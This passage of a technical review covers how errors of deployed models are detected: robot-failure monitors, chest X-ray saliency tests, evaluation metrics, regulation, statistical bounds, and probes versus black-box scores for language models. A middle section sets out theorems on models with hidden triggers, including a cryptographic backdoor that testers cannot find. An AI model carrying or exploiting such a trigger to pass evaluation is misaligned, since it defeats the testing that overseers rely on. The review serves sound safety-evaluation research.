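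Both of these detectors use the policy's internal activations. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) instead uses software that tracks the objects and the robot's hand in the camera image, so an outsider with a camera and the robot's position readings could use it. The better of its two detectors, TPC, compares each object's path with the closest path from successful demonstrations and checks whether the objects move in relation to one another as they usually do. In one example, a robot setting a table put a cup in the wrong place. The cup's own path looked normal because cups can stand in many places, but its position relative to the other objects did not.

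The researchers used four public tasks and two new ones, setting a table and sorting waste on a conveyor belt. They scored each time step with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for flags unrelated to the failures. With a threshold set from successful runs, TPC scored 0.68 on the public tasks and 0.64 on the new ones. The best competing methods scored 0.22 and 0.33, respectively.

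The ranking of the competing methods depended on how their thresholds were set. When each method used its best possible threshold, simple comparisons of paths were the strongest competing methods on both the public and the new tasks. When thresholds were set from successful runs, the strongest competing method was an image-based one on the public tasks and a density-based one on the new tasks.

Rolland and colleagues count false alarms per step, but a low rate per step can still mean a high rate per run. If a detector flagged 1% of normal steps at random, a run of 300 normal steps would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, so the chance would be lower, but an operator would still need to know the rate per run. TPC tracks only the centre of each object, so it can't detect that a cup is upside down if the cup is in the right place.

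Tests on real robots are often too small to measure a detector's accuracy precisely. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a detector that reads the policy's activations caught 8 of 11 failures in a task at a stove, typically two seconds before the operator stepped in. It raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs. The usual 95% confidence intervals are 39% to 94% for its sensitivity and under 1% to 53% for its false-alarm rate.

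### Chest X-rays at four hospitals

Medical images are useful for testing error detectors because researchers can collect a model's real errors without endangering anyone. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria published one of the larger tests of this kind in November 2026, in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each classifier made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as fluid or an enlarged heart. When a classifier reported a finding, it was wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the classifier and the site.

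The researchers tested whether a heatmap could expose these errors. A heatmap (or saliency map) shows which parts of the image influenced the classifier, and doctors might expect a wrong answer to come with a heatmap that highlights areas outside the chest. The researchers calculated a concentration score by dividing the share of the heatmap inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. They compared this score with the margin, which is the distance between the classifier's own score and its cut-off for reporting a finding. Calculating the margin requires only grey-box access.

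The margin detected wrong findings modestly well, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69. The heatmap score was usually close to chance, and its best AUROC was 0.62, for one classifier in Hanoi. That classifier reported 1,160 findings there, of which 57% were wrong. Based on the published shares, doctors who reviewed the half with the smallest margins would have seen 63% of the wrong findings and 33% of the correct ones. Reviewing the half with the least concentrated heatmaps would have covered 56% of the wrong findings and 43% of the correct ones.

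Combining the two scores could make detection worse. At the training hospital, this classifier's wrong findings had slightly more concentrated heatmaps after accounting for the other evidence, so the combined detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relation was reversed, and adding the heatmap score lowered the AUROC by 0.023.

The classifiers' own cut-offs also transferred badly. At Stanford, one classifier still separated X-rays with fluid in the lungs from those without fairly well (AUROC over 0.82). But with the cut-off from the training hospital, it found less than 1% of the cases with fluid, compared with 42% before. A detector's threshold could fail in the same way, so a hospital should check the threshold on its own cases before relying on it.

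### The test beds compared

| Test bed | Access assumed | Failures | Withheld from the designer | False alarms reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST 2026 driving benchmark | Driving images | Altered images, not wrong decisions | Does not apply | As part of F1 |
| Xiong and colleagues, recorded drives | Planner's predictions; activations for two detectors | Dangerous plans on real recordings | Driving sequences only | Yes, per minute |
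| Xiong and colleagues, simulator | The same | Simulated crashes | Scenes only | Not for normal driving |
| Xu and colleagues | Activations and planned movements | Simulated and real | All failures | Yes, per run |
| Römer and colleagues | Activations and repeated samples | Simulated and real | All failures in training, but not in choosing settings | Yes, per run |
| Rolland and colleagues | Camera and robot position | Annotated failures in robot recordings | All failures in training and calibration | Yes, per step |
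| Chapagai and colleagues | Scores; activations for heatmaps | Real | Other hospitals, but no failure type | Only indirectly |

Only Robot-WATCHDOG both monitors the policy from outside and trains on successes alone. The head-scan ensemble described earlier also worked from outside and reported false alarms on real errors, but it needed thousands of labelled scans.

### Why the winner changes with the measure

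FD-Shifts (Jaeger et al., 2023) was an attempt to compare rival methods under the same conditions. It tests confidence scores on ordinary images and several kinds of changed images, and counts the classifier's errors on all of them. Its main measure, AURC, gives a lot of weight to confident errors.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* reran the FD-Shifts comparison with 13 scores on six datasets. It replaced AURC with AUGRC, which averages the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted. For a classifier with accuracy a,

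AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2.

With an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.8, this comes to 0.018 + 0.005 = 0.023. Averaged over all thresholds, 2.3% of outputs would be undetected errors. Switching measures changed the top three methods on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, AURC had ranked one method above another that had a more accurate classifier and ranked its errors better. The better method scored worse because a few of its 446 errors were made with very high confidence, on pictures that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

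A sealed product's accuracy is fixed, so AUGRC ranks its error detectors in the same order as AUROC. Switching from AUROC to AUGRC therefore can't help a hospital choose between detectors for RAPID ICH. Both measures also average over thresholds that the hospital would never use.

For example, two hypothetical detectors might check the same model, which has produced 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. Detector A gives almost every error a moderately high suspicion score. Detector B identifies 60 of the errors very clearly but barely detects the other 40.

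| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught at a 1% false-alarm rate (99 false alarms) | 10 | 60 |
| Errors caught at a 20% false-alarm rate (1,980 false alarms) | 95 | 65 |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.78 |

(The AUROCs assume that sensitivity rises in a straight line between these points, from 0% when nothing is flagged to 100% when everything is.)

A clinic that can review about 150 flagged scans should choose B, despite its much lower AUROC. With more staff, the clinic could run A at the higher rate and catch 35 more errors than B catches at the lower rate, but it would also get 1,881 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does more harm than about 54 unnecessary reviews. A car needs a much lower false-alarm rate. If it checks its plan twice a second, it makes 7,200 checks an hour, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 72 false flags an hour.

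Setting a fixed threshold doesn't remove every disagreement. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that one method can do better than another when a system keeps 50% to 70% of its outputs, but worse when it keeps 80%. That method may then have the better average, even though it is the worse choice for a hospital that needs to keep 80%. *Overcoming Common Flaws* suggests averaging over only the relevant range when that range is known.

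Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If a bleed detector misses a large bleed or marks a harmless calcium deposit, AURC counts one error either way. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC although one lets through more harmful mistakes, and that AURC can even be better for the system that does worse when errors are weighted by harm.

More flexible measures can make a method look better without improving it. *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, which uses separate thresholds for familiarity and confidence, reports the best F1 over all pairs of thresholds. This score can't be lower than the best F1 with one threshold, because the second threshold can be set to accept everything. But if the thresholds are chosen beforehand instead of on the test data, a pair can do worse than a single threshold.

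The measures that best fit an operator's needs keep the two kinds of harm separate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reports a residual hazard, the danger that remains despite the detector, and an availability cost, the performance lost because of it. In the invented example, B leaves 40 errors undetected at the lower rate and interrupts 99 correct outputs. Someone who knows how much harm each missed error and each interruption would do can then judge whether B is worth using.

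### What the rules ask for

EU law requires monitoring but leaves the choice of method largely to the manufacturer. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance and safety throughout its life, and the AI Act places a similar duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. In aviation, the holder of an aircraft's type certificate must collect and analyse reports of failures, and report any failure that could make the aircraft unsafe. None of these rules sets a minimum sensitivity or a maximum false-alarm rate for detectors of wrong outputs.

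ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise when a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that the standard requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal and test targets to show that the system meets it. Burton treats a detector as one measure that can stop a model's error from becoming an unsafe action. If a model is wrong on 1% of inputs and a detector catches 60% of those errors in time, the figure to compare with the criterion is the 0.4% of inputs that still lead to an uncorrected error.

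A measured failure rate is reliable only if the test inputs resemble those on the road. Burton points out that nobody can fully describe how often each situation occurs in real traffic, so any such rate is an approximation. Burton therefore recommends combining these tests with other evidence, including an analysis of what causes the model's errors and how well each safeguard stops them.

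## What can a detector without model access not guarantee?

Nobody can test a model on every input it will ever receive, so part of its behaviour always stays unobserved. Suppose a supplier has two versions of a tool that finds bleeds on scans. They give the same answer on every scan a hospital has sent, but the second version misses every bleed on scans from a make of scanner the hospital doesn't yet own. A detector with black-box access receives the same inputs and outputs for both versions, so if it passes the sound version, it also passes the faulty one.

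More observations leave fewer inputs on which the two versions could differ, but most possible scans remain untried. To conclude anything about the untried scans, the hospital needs an assumption that connects them to the scans it has seen. The usual assumption is that both come from the same source in the same proportions, which at least lets the hospital put an upper limit on the failure rate.

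### What a run without failures shows

If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no complications. They credited it to Hanley and stated it for sample sizes above 30.

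After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, a run of that length without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million trials would require about three million trials without a failure. A hospital doing ten scans a day would need more than 800 years to complete them. A single failure during the run would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials.

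The bound also requires someone to know that every output was right. If a detector checks the outputs and catches only a share s of the errors, a run of n outputs without a flag limits only the rate of errors it can catch, s × p, where p is the overall error rate. The bound on p then becomes 3/(sn). If s is 60%, 3,000 outputs without a flag give a bound of 1 in 600. Nobody knows s for unexpected errors, so the absence of flags gives no bound on their rate.

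The trials must also resemble later use. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, requires independent events with a constant probability. Three thousand frames from one video are not independent, and a change in the patients can change the probability. If only 60 of the 3,000 clean scans are of children, the bound for children alone is 3/60, or 5%. If the hospital then opens a children's ward and half its scans come from children, the old tests can't rule out an overall error rate of about 2.5%, 25 times the original bound.

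### A condition that tests rarely meet

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, February 2026) derives limits on evaluating models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition. Such a model acts exactly like a safe one until it receives an input that meets the condition, called a trigger. Triggers make up a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of inputs after deployment. For example, a self-driving car might rarely be tested in snow and then be driven in a snowy region.

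If the error rate is ℓ₁ on triggers and ℓ₀ on other inputs, the error rate in use is

R = δℓ₁ + (1 − δ)ℓ₀.

A safe model has an error rate of ℓ₀ everywhere, so the two models' error rates in use differ by δL, where L is the gap between ℓ₁ and ℓ₀.

The first theorem covers a tester who draws m test inputs at random and then estimates R. The expected number of exposures to the condition is mε, and the chance of no exposure is (1 − ε)^m. Without an exposure, the tester can't tell the two models apart, and any estimate is at least δL/2 away from the truth for one of them. A tester who can't tell them apart will be on the wrong side half the time. For at least one of the two models, the average error of the estimate is therefore at least

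(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose snow occurs in 1 test in 1,000 but on half the owner's trips, and the car fails on one snowy trip in five and never otherwise. The true failure rate on the owner's trips is then 10%. With 100 tests, the expected number of snowy tests is 0.1, and the theorem gives an average error of at least 2.3 percentage points. With 3,000 tests, the expected number is 3, and the minimum average error falls to about 0.12 percentage points.

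Those 3,000 tests also give a 95% chance of at least one exposure, but an exposure doesn't always produce a visible failure. This car fails on only one snowy trip in five, so a 95% chance of seeing a failure would take about 15,000 tests.

### Testers who choose their queries

A tester who thinks of snow can simply test the car in snow. The second theorem therefore uses triggers that have nothing in common. A randomly chosen mathematical function scatters them over all possible inputs, so each new query has the same chance ε of finding one, however cleverly the tester chooses it. After m queries, the chance of having found any is at most mε. The average error in the worst case is at least

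(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound contains ε where the first had δ. In the snow example, it is 0.0045 percentage points after 100 queries, about 1/500 of the bound for random tests. Srivastava explains that it is so small because, if triggers are scattered at random, users also meet them at an average rate of only ε. So the theorem doesn't show that a tester who chooses queries must miss a large risk. Many accidental errors also share a feature that a tester can look for. One example is the reversed effect of unconsciousness that GPT-6 Astra found in a stroke model.

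A third theorem uses cryptography to show that a condition almost never met in tests can be met by every input in use. It relies on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves only if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Random inputs almost never match, and a tester without the key has almost no chance of finding a match in any practical amount of time. Someone with the key can make every input match, so δ = 1.

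The proof assumes that such functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the tester can't compute the function separately. Otherwise the tester could pick any second part, calculate the matching first part and submit the pair. Ordinary scans and road scenes don't contain secret keys, so this result applies to sabotage, not accidental errors.

### The bound for reading internals

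The last theorem gives the tester a probe, a program that reads the model's internals and reports whether the hidden condition is present. If the probe is right with probability α₁ when the condition is present and α₀ when it is absent, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate R within an error r, with a failure probability of at most η, the theorem asks for

m ≥ (18 / (γ²r²)) ln(12/η)

samples from actual use and the same number of test samples. For a probe that is right 90% of the time in both cases, an error of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 62,000 of each.

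The comparison with black-box testing is uneven, because this tester has samples from actual use and black-box testers don't. Anyone with 738 random outputs from actual use who knew which were wrong could estimate the error rate just as precisely by counting the errors, without access to the model. However, the probe method needs the right answers only for the tests, not for outputs in use.

The proof also contains an error, because its formulas for correcting the probe's mistakes are biased in general. Suppose the condition is present in 10% of inputs, both in tests and in use, and the model fails exactly when it is present. With the 90% probe, the error rate estimated by the published formulas approaches 1.2% as the sample grows, although the true rate is 10%. Better formulas could remove the bias, but they would need enough test cases in which the condition is present, and the published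 bound doesn't account for this requirement.

| Result | Main assumptions | Are real systems likely to meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests | No data from later use; the model looks safe until the condition occurs | Roughly, for a rare condition nobody thought to test |
| Chosen queries | Triggers have no common feature | Often not, since many accidental errors share one |
| Cryptography | A secret key, and inputs made with it | Only after deliberate sabotage |
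| Probing | Samples from use; a probe of known accuracy | Samples are often available, but the accuracy is rarely known for an unexpected error |

Srivastava notes that these are worst cases, and that they don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

### A detector that runs during use

The two theorems about random tests and chosen queries assume the evaluator can't access the inputs the model will receive in use. A detector that runs alongside the model can access them. Ten random tests of the car have a 1% chance of including snow, but ten of the owner's trips have a 99.9% chance. Once the car does something in snow that a safe car wouldn't, the observed behavior of the two models differs.

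The detector still needs another source of evidence, such as a second model or equations for the car's motion, to recognise the output as wrong. It also has to recognise the error in time, because the first failure may cause a crash. Running a detector during use can therefore prevent harm, but it provides no guarantee beforehand.

Even full access to the model wouldn't remove every limit. If two patients' scans are identical in every pixel and only one patient has a bleed, an ordinary network computes the same activations and gives the same answer for both. No detector that relies only on the scan and the model can tell which answer is wrong.

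### How much access helps in practice

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare detection with and without model access on the same language models. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) tested four commercial models on two sets of mathematics problems, two sets of factual questions and one reading comprehension set. They computed many suspicion scores for each answer and trained classifiers on labelled answers to combine them. The black-box scores mostly compared an answer with ten more answers to the same question. The scores that the researchers call white-box used the model's word probabilities, which this report classes as grey-box access.

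The table shows AUROCs averaged over the five sets of questions, using the best of four ways to combine the scores in each case.

| Model | Black-box scores | Word probabilities from one answer | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Chauhan and colleagues conclude that combinations of black-box scores are nearly as good as combinations of all the scores. That is fair on average, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash on one set of mathematics problems, adding the other scores raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.90. The black-box scores also require more computation, because they need ten extra answers per question.

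Users of a black-box model can also ask it follow-up questions. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) trained a simple classifier on the model's probabilities of answering "yes" to about 50 yes-or-no questions asked after each answer, such as whether that answer was correct. On several benchmarks, this classifier predicted errors at least as well as one that used the model's activations. If a provider hides the probabilities, users can approximate them by repeated sampling.

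Activations are most useful when a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compares semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, with a probe trained on activations. These are the AUROCs on trivia questions.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
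| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Many of Qwen's answers, right and wrong, had zero entropy, but the probe gave them different scores. Combining the two methods usually worked better than entropy alone. But the probe, unlike entropy, was trained on labelled answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model access.

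Another comparison favours probes by a larger margin but has the same problem. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for invented names, dates and citations in long answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. But they had trained the probes on about 25,000 samples, most of them long answers whose facts another language model had labelled using web searches.

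Obeso and colleagues also tested each probe on text written by other models, which they ran through the probe's own model. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text that the probe's own model had written. Someone who buys a sealed language model could therefore get most of the benefit by attaching a probe to a different, open model. Probes on smaller models were weaker, and all the probes did worse on text from larger models, so this may work less well when the sealed model is much more capable than the open one.

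### Whose activations matter?

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's activations contain information about its own errors that another model's activations lack. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's activations or a different model's. Over all questions, probes that used the model's own activations had no consistent advantage.

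Models of similar size tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which could hide any advantage of using a model's own activations. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. Among these, a model's own activations raised the AUROC on factual questions by about 0.015 to 0.034 for the three main models, but still gave no consistent advantage in mathematics. The researchers suggest that factual errors depend on what a particular model has memorised, while any model can detect how difficult a mathematics problem is.

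Another fair test is to add activations to a strong black-box or grey-box detector and measure the improvement. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) did this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, using the same data and evaluation rules for both versions. AUROC rose by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. These small gains are consistent with the stroke-model audit, in which having the weights added almost nothing to GPT-6 Astra's description of two networks.

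Requiring access to a model's internals can rule out the best models. *ACT as Human* (2025) compared ways to estimate which labels a model had got wrong. White-box methods beat the best black-box method on only two of six datasets, mainly because they couldn't use the most powerful models, which were closed.

### What internal detectors take for granted

A detector that reads a model's internals can also rely on a pattern that has little to do with errors. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe photographs and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. The best internal detector measured how strongly the model's calculations drew on the image for each word. Its average AUROC across six models was 0.81, compared with 0.72 for the better of two scores based on word probabilities.

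Measuring how late an object appeared in the description gave 0.80 and required only black-box access. Invented objects tend to come late, after the model has mentioned the obvious ones. When the researchers shortened the text before an object, the internal detector's score changed mostly because the object had moved forward. When they asked one model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, invented objects came earlier and the detector's performance fell almost to chance.

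*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports a similar failure with text. Detectors trained on Llama models' activations for one collection of questions were close to random on another, even when the two collections involved similar tasks. This was true of both simple probes and more elaborate methods. A high score on familiar data therefore does not guarantee that a probe will detect an unexpected error, even with full access to the model.
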